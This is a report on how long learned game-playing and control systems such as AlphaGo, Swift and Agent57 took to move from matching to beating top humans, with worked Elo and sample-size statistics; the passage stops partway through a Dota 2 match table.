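# How fast learned control systems go from matching to beating the best humans

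## What is being measured: learned control, human level and the time between two thresholds

A learned control system is a program that chooses actions moment by moment, using skill it acquired through training rather than rules a programmer wrote. Some play board games such as Go and chess; others fly racing drones, return table tennis balls or run on legs. In several of these activities they now beat the best people, and researchers who study AI progress ask how long the systems took to go from winning some matches against top experts to winning most of them. For Go alone, published figures range from eight hours to more than thirty years. All of these figures are correct, but they start at different levels of play and count different kinds of time, and much of any argument about the speed of progress is about these differences.

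### The control loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop of sensing, estimating the state of the world and choosing an action. A good example is drone racing, which *Autonomous Drone Racing* (Hanover and colleagues, 2023) describes as flying a four-rotor drone through a series of gates, in a given order, in the least time and without collisions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) explain how their drone, Swift, does this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*.

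As Swift approaches a gate, its camera takes 30 images a second, and an inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation much more often. A neural network finds the gate's corners in the image. The onboard computer compares these corners with a map of the track to work out where the drone is, and a Kalman filter combines this position with a running estimate of the drone's motion. The resulting state consists of 15 numbers that describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation. Another 12 numbers give the position of the next gate's corners relative to the drone, and four more record the previous action. A second, small network turns these 31 numbers into four, which set the total thrust and the rotation rate about each of three axes. An ordinary flight controller converts those into motor commands, and the cycle repeats.

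Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. Kaufmann and colleagues put it at 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. At 22 metres a second, about the top speed in those races, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and almost five metres in 220.

Engineers can let the trained network handle more of the control loop. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology whose network commands the motors directly, 500 times a second, instead of going through a conventional flight controller. Its camera takes 90 images a second. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone travels about 31 centimetres between images and less than 6 centimetres between commands.

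A Go program faces fewer constraints than a system that controls a physical machine. It receives the exact board position, has no motor delays, and can spend seconds or minutes on a move.

### How the systems learn

The policy is the trained function that turns the state into the next action. In Swift it is the small network with 31 inputs and four outputs. Swift acquired it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. Swift's formula rewards progress towards the next gate, keeping the camera pointed at that gate and smooth commands, and it penalises crashes. The policy finds a racing line without being given one.

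Trial and error with real drones would be slow and break many of them, so the trials happen in a simulator, a program that computes how the drone would move. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. But a simulator always differs slightly from the physical world, and they report that policies trained purely in simulation perform poorly on real hardware unless something corrects for the errors. Board games such as Go don't have this problem, because their rules, written as code, simulate the game exactly.

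A board game needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one by training the system against copies or earlier versions of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how the AI company DeepMind did this for Go. The network starts with only the rules and plays games against itself, combined with a search that looks some moves ahead. Training then tunes the network to predict both the moves that the search picked and the eventual winner. The improved network goes back into the search, the next games are slightly better, and the cycle repeats. The system always faces an opponent of about its own strength, which no human could provide over millions of games. Swift used no self-play. It flew for the fastest time and took no account of the other drone.

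### Which human, and at what level?

This report measures speed as the time between two thresholds, each judged under stated conditions. A system is human-competitive when it can win some matches against top experts or score within their range. It is superhuman when it beats the best available people more often than not, and by more than chance explains. The closing interval is the time from the first good evidence of human-competitive performance to the first good evidence of superhuman performance. If a system is human-competitive but there is no good evidence yet of superhuman performance, the interval is open, and we can state only its minimum length.

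Other writers put the thresholds elsewhere. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work, reserves "superhuman" for a program that always wins. It places computer chess among exceptionally good humans just before 1996 and calls it superhuman in 2006, an interval of about ten years. Someone who takes the finish to be the 1997 match, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, gets little more than one year from the same start. (Chess programs of that era relied mostly on hand-written knowledge, but the arithmetic works the same way for learned ones.)

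The measured time depends even more on the choice of starting level. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) explains that human Go ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. She finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and she dates superhuman play to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie. Progress was not steady between those dates. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, writes that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo, and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off. AlphaGo then advanced quickly, beating the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, holder of 18 international titles, in March 2016, according to *Mastering the Game of Go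 without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

| Level that starts the clock in Go | Evidence | Time until the Ke Jie match, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Programs better than beginners by 1987 (Grace) | More than 30 years |
| Strong amateur | Plateau before AlphaGo, no firm start date (Plaat) | Several years at least |
| Professional | Win over Fan Hui, October 2015 (Silver and colleagues) | 19 months |
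| World-class professional | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 (Silver and colleagues) | 14 months |

Some of this shortening comes from the scale itself. Grace notes that the top Go ranks seem to sit closer together than the lower ones, so a program improving at a steady pace would still cross the last few faster than the first few. An interval measured from "professional" will therefore look short next to one measured from "beginner", whatever the rate of improvement.

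Drone racing has no such ladder of ranks, and its labels are looser. Swift's three opponents are all called champions, but one was a world champion of the Drone Racing League, one had twice won another international cup and one was a three-time champion of Switzerland. Test conditions also differ. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song et al., 2023) reports a policy that outraced the same three pilots, but the policy received its almost exact position from an external motion-capture system, which the pilots did not have. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was "competitive" against a champion in an arena without it. The paper's title uses "pro-level" for both results, but the opponents and conditions were different, so neither result can replace the other when dating a threshold.

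### Three clocks

Even with both thresholds fixed, there are three ways to count the time between them.

The broadest measure is calendar time for a whole field, such as Grace's thirty-odd years for Go. Those years include long stretches in which nobody had the right method, or hardware fast enough to try it. Plaat dates one important search method to 2006, and says that until 2013 people widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate for games.

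Calendar time within one project is much shorter, because a project tends to start when the ingredients are ready. AlphaGo took 19 months to go from its first win over a professional to its win over the top-ranked player, while its developers redesigned and retrained it. The interval depends on whether one dates the event or the announcement. Swift's races took place in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's press notice *Drone race*, but the journal article appeared at the end of August 2023. The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in a public knockout tournament in April 2025, 34 months after Swift's races but less than 20 months after the article. The longer interval is closer to how long the engineering took, although someone following the public record would have seen the shorter one.

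The third way to measure speed is by training time, which can be strikingly short. AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned purely by self-play, started from random moves. Silver and colleagues write that after three hours it was capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals, and after 36 it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that a successor, AlphaZero, passed the Lee Sedol version after eight hours, the leading chess program after four, and the leading shogi program in under two. Drone policies can train even faster, in 50 minutes for Swift and ten for the policy of Song and colleagues.

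These hours understate how much computation and practice the training involved. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so eight hours of training amounts to 40,000 chip-hours, or about four and a half years on a single chip. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. The training curves also compare the systems with other programs rather than with people. AlphaGo Zero played no human at hour 36, so its level relative to humans at that point is inferred from the older version's match against Lee Sedol.

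So "decades", "a year" and "days" can all be true of Go. More than thirty years passed between beginner-level programs and superhuman ones. A little over a year separated AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol from its win over Ke Jie. Once the method existed, one training run went from random play to superhuman play in a day and a half. That last figure helps estimate how soon someone with a working method could repeat the result, but it is a poor guide to how soon anyone will find a method for a new task. Closing intervals are therefore best stated in calendar time, with training time alongside.

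### Elo ratings and lap times

Game projects usually track progress in Elo ratings, a scale originally designed for chess players. If *d* is one player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference that a match result implies: d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)), with *s* the share of points won.

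After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, and won 89 of them. Here s is 0.89, the ratio 0.89/0.11 is 8.09, its logarithm is 0.908, and 400 times that is about 363 points. With only 100 games, the 95% confidence range is wide, from about 255 to 470 points. Silver and colleagues also rated both programs in a separate tournament with quicker moves. The ratings were 5,185 and 4,858, a difference of 327 points, which is within that range.

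Grace uses the same result to date superhuman play. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 does not prove that it was the better player, because the match had only three games. But if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him, then the version that beat it 89 times in 100 should beat him more than half the time. An 89% win rate corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, so the stronger version is above Ke Jie unless the May version trails him by at least that much. I see no reason to doubt this for Go in 2017, though the argument assumes that differences in strength add up across a chain of opponents, which can fail when one player has a peculiar weakness.

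Clean sweeps and frequent draws can also make match results misleading. AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. The Elo formula has no finite answer for that score, so the result only sets a minimum on the gap. Draws have the opposite effect and shrink the measured gap. AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, and that score of 64 points out of 100 corresponds to a difference of just 100 Elo. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that frequent draws compress the scale in chess.

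An Elo rating has no upper limit because it measures a player only against others in the same pool. Each new version that beats its predecessor 89 times in 100 adds another 363 points, and the gains would stop only if play became perfect. Lap times, by contrast, have a minimum set by thrust, drag and the length of the track. Swift's lap was 75 metres long, and a drone holding 22 metres a second through every turn would still need 3.4 seconds. Margins stay small near such a minimum. Swift's best three-lap race was half a second faster than the best human one. A drone that gains half a second and a Go program that gains a thousand points may both have gone from human-competitive to superhuman, so they should be compared by when each one's chance of beating the best human rose clearly above one half.

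## When a claim of superhuman performance is justified

A closing interval ends with the first good evidence that a system beats the best people, so its length depends on what counts as good evidence. A sound claim needs strong enough opponents, the same conditions for both sides, and enough games to rule out luck. The human players should also have had time to prepare, someone with no stake in the outcome should keep score, and the evidence should include typical results as well as the best one. Well-known claims have fallen short on each of these requirements.

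### Strong enough opponents

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training robot arms that starts from human demonstrations and continues with reinforcement learning on the real machine. One of its eight tasks is a tabletop version of bowling. The arm pushes a small curling stone across a very smooth surface towards six pins 60 centimetres away, and an attempt succeeds if all six fall. In a match with 25 attempts a side, the robot succeeded 25 times and the human players 14.

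Luck is an implausible explanation, because if the two sides had been equally good, the chance of all 11 failures falling on the human side would be about one in 8,000. The weak point is that Lei and colleagues describe the opponents only as "several human players", which doesn't indicate how skilled or practised they were. They are more specific about the people in another task, pushing a T-shaped block into a slot. In the time the robot took to finish 20 trials, an expert, who had recorded the demonstrations, finished 17 and a novice finished 13.

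The paper's imitation results also suggest that better bowlers were available. A policy trained only to imitate 100 human demonstrations succeeded in 40 of 50 bowling attempts (80%), while the players in the match succeeded in 56% of theirs. Lei and colleagues write that the demonstrator's skill effectively limits what imitation can achieve. So the demonstrator was probably better than the players, unless the team left failed attempts out of the demonstrations.

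The researchers built this game, so there are no professional players to test the robot against. The robot trained for 562 attempts, including demonstrations, over about six and a half hours. A stronger test would give a group of people the same number of attempts and then match the robot against the best of them. The current result shows only that a trained robot beat several people who may hardly have played the game.

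### The Atari dispute

A longer argument about weak opponents concerns the Atari 2600, an early home video-game console. Researchers use its games to test whether one learning method can master many tasks, and the usual set has 57 games. DeepMind's DQN, which Plaat describes as learning joystick actions directly from the pixels on the screen, made the games a standard test in the 2010s. Scores in different games are on very different scales, so researchers convert them:

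human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In the table that *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) reproduces, random play at Pong scores −20.7 and the human 14.6. The maximum is 21, so a perfect program gets 41.7/35.3, or 118%. At Breakout, random play scores 1.6 and the human 27.9. The game ends at 864 points, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026), so a perfect program gets 862.4/26.3, or about 3,280%. The two percentages differ only because the human was much further from perfect at Breakout. At the basketball game Double Dunk, the human beat random play by 2.2 points, so each extra point adds 45 percentage points to a program's score.

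Papers describe the human baseline for Atari games differently. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* mentions an "expert human game player" who averaged 31 at Breakout in DeepMind's early work. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the usual baseline a beginner's, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the "2-hour human baseline". These descriptions are consistent if the tester was good at video games in general but had played each one for only about two hours. A player with so little practice at a game is a poor measure of human ability at it.

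DeepMind met this standard in 2020 with Agent57, the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The best earlier systems had beaten it on 51 and 52 games, and often learned almost nothing in the rest. In Skiing, for instance, the reward comes only at the end of the run, so the program has trouble connecting a missed gate with its penalty. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to score at all. Agent57 trains 32 related policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a selection rule favours whichever have recently earned the most points.

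Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, and they treat it as a mark of "reasonable performance". Toromanoff and colleagues had already measured the gap by applying the usual formula to human world records for 58 games. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's level and the mean was about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. It looked twice as good as a human on the typical game, but by its developers' own figures it beat the world record in only two games.

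Later results are mixed. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, found that the leading programs, including Agent57, had left at least 35 of 57 world records unbroken. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, reported a system that had passed 24 records, which leaves 33. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same system averages about 77% of record level when each game is capped at 200%, and that no agent exceeds 80%. Without the cap, Agent57 averages 126% of the world records by Fan's calculation, because a few enormous scores outweigh the many games in which it trails.

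World records are probably too high a standard, although the tester's scores are too low. A record is the best result of many attempts by many people, whereas these agents' scores are averages. An agent could beat the record holder in most head-to-head games and still never match the record. The proper comparison is with the record holder's typical score, which a list of records does not include.

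The time taken to close the gap with humans depends heavily on which human baseline is used. DQN reached the level of a human tester in many games by 2015, and Agent57 did so in all of them by 2020, about five years later. Measured against human records, the gap was still open in more than half of the games in 2023.

Researchers still use the Atari benchmark, mostly for its hardest games and for new kinds of system. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, claim the best results so far on the ten hardest games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, simplified the games and found that trained agents' scores dropped sharply, while people could still play them. A high score on the original game therefore supports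 few claims beyond that exact game.

### Matched conditions

Beating even a champion is weak evidence of superhuman performance if the system and the champion are doing different tasks. *AtariBench* (2026) tests models that take in images as well as text on 20 fast-paced Atari games, and pauses the game while the model computes its next moves. This is a sensible way to study how well a model understands the screen. But a human player gets no pauses, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model could beat that player in real time.

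Unequal conditions can also favour the humans. Most Atari studies stop a game after 30 minutes, and some after five, while people set the world records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows with the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit and stopped a game only after five minutes without reward. Their version of Rainbow beat no world records with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit, and three with no limit.

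Some advantages are harder to see. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. A program can therefore memorise a winning sequence of moves without learning to react to anything. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the program chose. They also withheld the signal that a life had been lost, and gave the program all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. Under these conditions, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%.

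In physical tasks, the comparison can also be unequal because of differences in sensors and reaction times. The racing drone, for example, received its position from motion-capture cameras. In the strategy game StarCraft II, people disputed how fast DeepMind's program AlphaStar could act, even with limits on its actions. Complete equality is impossible, since a drone has no eyes and a pilot has no inertial sensor, but anyone claiming superhuman performance can still list the remaining differences and say which side each one helps.

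### Enough games

Swift, the racing drone from Zurich, won 15 of its 25 races against three champion pilots. That is a win rate of 60%, but how much does it reveal about the rate over a very long series? Wilson's method gives a range of plausible values. With *p* the observed share of wins, *n* the number of games and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

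Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 41% to 77% for its true win rate. That range includes an even match, and it also includes Swift being slightly worse than the pilots. If the two sides were equal, Swift would still win 15 or more races in about 21% of such series. The races are good evidence that Swift was human-competitive, but the win count alone does not establish that it was superhuman. Swift would have needed at least 18 wins in 25 to rule out an even match at the usual 5% level.

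The number of games needed depends on how large an advantage the test should detect. Suppose the true win rate is *p*, and the developers want an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Ignoring draws, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success (the test's power). For *p* = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 gives 13.92, and squaring that gives 193.9, so the test needs 194 games.

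| True win rate | Equivalent Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 783 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 80% | 241 | 20 |

If a competitor's true win rate is 60%, a series of 25 races has only about a 15% chance of showing that it is better than its opponent. A small advantage can therefore go unproven for a long time, and the date of proof may depend more on how many races the organisers are willing to run than on the engineering. Large advantages take fewer races to prove. Six wins out of six are enough to reject an even match, since equal competitors would produce a sweep by either side only 3% of the time.

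These calculations assume that the organisers fixed the number of games in advance. If developers check the score after every game and stop when it looks good, they will find a "significant" lead between equal players far more often than 5% of the time.

The calculations also treat each game as an independent trial, and races against a few pilots are not. A pilot who struggles with one corner will probably struggle with it in every race, and a pilot who works out the drone's racing line can use that knowledge in the next one. Eight races against one person therefore reveal less than single races against eight people. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of games per opponent and ρ is the correlation between results against the same opponent. With 25 races, three pilots and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is about 1.7.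 The 25 races then carry as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 35% to 80%. (The 0.1 is only an illustration, as three pilots are too few to estimate it well.)

Pooling results can also hide the most important comparison, which is with the best human. A drone might win all eight races against the weakest of three pilots, seven of nine against the second and none of eight against the best. It would have won 15 of 25 races, but it would clearly not be superhuman. More races against the same three pilots would reduce the uncertainty about how the drone compares with them, but would add little about how it compares with the best pilot who did not take part.

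### Typical runs and the best run

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same code can produce policies of very different quality, because they start from different random settings and learn from different experiences. Developers who train several policies and report only the best will overstate what the method normally achieves. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

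In some games, scores vary hugely between runs. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduces a more efficient successor to Agent57 and reports the new agent's Bank Heist score as 87,793 ± 104,612. A single lucky run could score several times the average.

Toromanoff and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting the best policy found during training. They recommend reporting the average over 100 consecutive games at fixed points in training instead. Many studies do less than this because repeated training takes so much computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week on a graphics processor to train one agent on one game, and about a year of processor time for all 61 games, so they did five training runs for only 14 of them.

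The best run still has value. AlphaGo needed only one policy good enough to beat Ke Jie, and a racing team will naturally enter its best drone. A claim that a *particular* trained policy is superhuman can rest on that policy alone, provided the developers chose it before the match and reported every game it played. A claim that a *method* produces superhuman players also requires evidence from the typical run. For the same reason, drone racing researchers should report the share of attempts that end in a crash along with the fastest lap.

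### Independent officials

Officials independent of the developers guard against both wishful scoring and mistakes. For some time, the best Atlantis score in the Atari literature was 2,311,815, from a well-known paper by OpenAI researchers. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this is almost certainly an error, because no program could score that much in the 30 minutes allowed. The first paper on another prominent method contained the same mistake with the time limit, and its authors later published a correction. In both cases the developers ran and scored the tests themselves.

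Physical tasks leave more room for judgement. In the bowling game, "more than five" of six pins must mean all six, but Lei and colleagues also describe the task as knocking down "almost all pins". An outsider would want that rule settled before the first attempt. During the robot's training, a human supervisor pressed a key to mark each success. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a contest with people, someone with no stake in the result should decide what counts as a success. That person would also record restarts, technical failures and abandoned games, since leaving these out can make an even match look like a comfortable win.

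### Time for the humans to prepare

Developers can study thousands of human games before a match, while the human opponents often face the system for the first time that day. This matters because people may learn to beat the system once they have studied it. According to the online discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, AlphaStar beat Serral, then the top human player, in a best-of-five series, but people later learned to beat it reliably with tactics aimed at its particular weaknesses. The source is a forum post, not a controlled test, but researchers later found similar weaknesses in very strong Go programs.

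When a task has no opponent, a system that succeeds 95% of the time is better than a person who succeeds 90% of the time. When there is an opponent, it also matters where the system fails. Suppose a program wins 95% of normal games and loses only those that reach one unusual type of position. An opponent who learns to force that position in half of the games will cut the win rate to 50%, even though the program hasn't changed.

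Human champions prepare for one another by studying past games, so a fair match should let them do the same with a machine. The organisers can release a set of the system's games, allow practice matches against the version that will compete, and state how many hours of preparation each person had. Preparation was very uneven on Atari. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 scored 3,094 at Alien after 1 billion frames of play, less than half of the human's 6,371 in the table above, and 252,890 after 90 billion. By Fan's conversion, 1 billion frames is about six months of continuous play and 90 billion is more than 47 years, while the human tester had about two hours to prepare.

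### Is "superhuman" too vague to use?

Some writers would drop the word "superhuman" altogether. They argue that a yes-or-no label doesn't show which people the system beats, what resources it uses, or which version of the task it performs. A program that beats every current player but would have lost to a retired champion at their peak is superhuman only if past players are left out of the comparison. Critics can point to Atari, where researchers called agents superhuman for outscoring a tester who had practiced for two hours, even though most of the world records still stood.

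The discussion of AlphaStar offers two ways to be more precise. Its opening post divides performance into four stages: below the top humans, better than them in normal play, beatable only by people who exploit its weaknesses, and better even than those people. The post puts AlphaStar in the third stage and chess programs in the fourth. A reply suggests naming two people instead of using one label: the highest-ranked person whom the system beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. This would give a range when the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. But distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even match would take about 194 games against each opponent.

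The best reply to the critics is that explicit conditions remove most of the vagueness. Both sides can accept that "after decades' worth of play, Agent57 averages more points than a tester with about two hours' practice in each of 57 games," while they could argue endlessly about whether "Agent57 is superhuman at Atari." They can then debate whether that tester is an interesting opponent, which is more useful. Measuring the speed of progress also requires a threshold to date, and a list of conditions provides one that other people can check. In practice, though, headlines tend to keep the word "superhuman" and drop the conditions.

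How much practice a system needed is important, but it is better reported as a separate number than made a condition for calling the system superhuman. Fan argues that a superhuman agent should learn faster than people and end up playing better, and suggests a limit of 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero would not count as superhuman at Go because it played millions of practice games, although no professional could expect to beat it.

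## Version records and training curves in game projects

Developers of a game program can save every version and play the versions against each other thousands of times. Their papers can therefore include curves that plot playing strength against training time, along with dated matches against people. The matches show when a program matched the best humans and when it began to beat them. The curves cover the months between matches, but they mostly compare programs with other programs.

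### AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

DeepMind held AlphaGo's first match against a professional in private. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, reports that the program had won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs before it beat Fan Hui 5–0 at DeepMind's London office in October 2015. AlphaGo also played him in five informal games with less thinking time, and won those only 3–2, according to a page of University of Alberta course notes. Fan Hui was only a 2 dan professional, so his defeat showed that AlphaGo had reached professional level, but not that it could win matches against top experts.

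AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 supplied that evidence, and the closing interval for Go starts with that match. A player exactly as strong as Lee Sedol would win at least four of five games against him about 19% of the time, so the score does not establish that AlphaGo was better.

The end of the interval depends on which match conditions count. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won them all. Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 94% on its true win rate. Even if the games were far from independent, the record is hard to explain unless Master was better than its opponents. The interval is ten months if online games count, or 14 months if it must end with a formal match, which Ke Jie played in May 2017.

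Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, rated the versions against each other with five seconds of thinking time per move:

| Version | Result against people | Elo rating | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's specialised chips |
| AlphaGo Master | Top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 specialised chips |
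| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | 5,185 | 4 specialised chips |

AlphaGo gained 595 rating points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, or 119 a month, and then 1,119 points in ten months, or 112 a month. The two rates are close, though they come from only three versions. At 115 points a month, a program would go from an expected score of 25% against a given player to 75%, a gain of about 380 points, in a little over three months. This period of even competition could have been longer, because ratings among related programs may exaggerate gains against people. Still, the match would probably have been one-sided if DeepMind had played Lee Sedol half a year earlier or later.

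The improvement came from redesign as well as more training. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* number the program in DeepMind's first paper version 13 and the one that played in Seoul, AlphaGo Lee, version 18. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind enlarged the networks and trained them for longer. The program also learned to judge positions from games played by the whole program instead of by its move-choosing network alone. Master used a newer kind of network and merged two separate networks into one. Silver and colleagues later tested these two changes separately and found that each added around 600 Elo points. The combined gain is about equal to the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master.

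### How self-play with tree search improves a policy

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each legal move, which is the network's guess at what to play. The other is a value between −1 and 1, its estimate of the final result for the player to move. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 short simulations from the current position. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

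Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the probability the network gives that move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. The simulation runs until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program updates Q for every move that led there.

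A small example shows how this corrects the network. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but positions after A average 0, an even game, while positions after B average 0.2, a 60% chance of winning. The program tries A first because of its higher probability. As visits to A accumulate, the second term shrinks and the averages start to determine which move it tries. With c set to 1, A ends up with about 133 visits and B with about 1,467, or 92% of the total.

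The program chooses its move according to the visits and plays the game to the end. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of that result, π is each move's share of the visits, and p is the network's probability for that move. The first term pulls the value estimates, and so the averages, towards real results. The second pulls the network's probabilities for this position from 70–30 towards 8–92. When a similar position comes up later, the search starts by favouring B, and the same 1,600 simulations can examine what follows B.

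Two precautions kept AlphaGo Zero from cycling through the same strategies during training. To keep its games varied, the program added random noise to its choices and picked the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to how often its search had visited them. Each new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network.

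None of these steps depends on the level of human play. AlphaGo Zero's target is whatever its own network recommends with 1,600 simulations, so the target improves whenever the network does. Silver and Hassabis describe the program as learning from the strongest player available, which is itself. A program that imitates experts, by contrast, has nothing left to copy once it matches them. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 3,055, below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search it was rated 5,185, so the target was still far ahead of the network.

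Silver and colleagues also tested imitation by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human Go games. This network played better than the self-taught program at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves. But the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

The process has limits, but there is no reason to expect them to fall at the level of the best human. Progress stops if the search no longer finds improvements or if the network is too small to learn them (DeepMind doubled the network's depth for the 40-day run). Self-play also teaches a program little about positions that its own games never reach, and people later found some that strong Go programs handled badly.

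### Dating human level on the Go curves

The training curves give a rough estimate of how much training AlphaGo Zero needed to go from matching the best humans to beating them. It surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, which is good evidence that it was competitive with top humans by then. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. By Wilson's method, its true win rate was at least 96%, equivalent to a lead of about 566 Elo points. If AlphaGo Zero was still no better than Lee Sedol by then, he would have to be 566 points stronger than a program that had beaten him 4–1. So going from matching to beating the best humans took at most a day and a half of training, compared with ten to 14 months for the project.

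AlphaZero's training curves for chess and shogi are of limited use for comparing it with people. Conventional programs had already beaten human champions in both games, and Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero only against those programs. It must have passed the best human in each game earlier in training, but nobody recorded when. AlphaZero passed the shogi program sooner than the chess program, probably because the shogi program was easier to beat, even though Plaat puts the number of possible positions at 10⁷¹ for shogi and only 10⁴⁷ for chess.

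In Go, the fully trained AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, barely enough to rule out an even match. AlphaZero's advance was its generality. DeepMind used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for three games, so a second research project after Go did not delay work on the other two.

### Dota 2

Games with hidden information, many simultaneous units and no pauses are harder to search. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base in a game of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one network each control a character. The network chooses an action every fourth frame, about 20,000 times a game, without search. A win or loss at the end is weak evidence of whether any one action was good, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate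 successes such as collecting gold and destroying towers.

OpenAI Five played the current version of itself in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. An action that wins slightly more often against an equal opponent becomes slightly more likely, and the opponent improves by the same amount. By repeating this process, self-play could pass human level here without a tree search, but it needed an enormous number of games.

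Berner and colleagues list the major matches against skilled players:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators' team | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and "Chinese Legends", one game each | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
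| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

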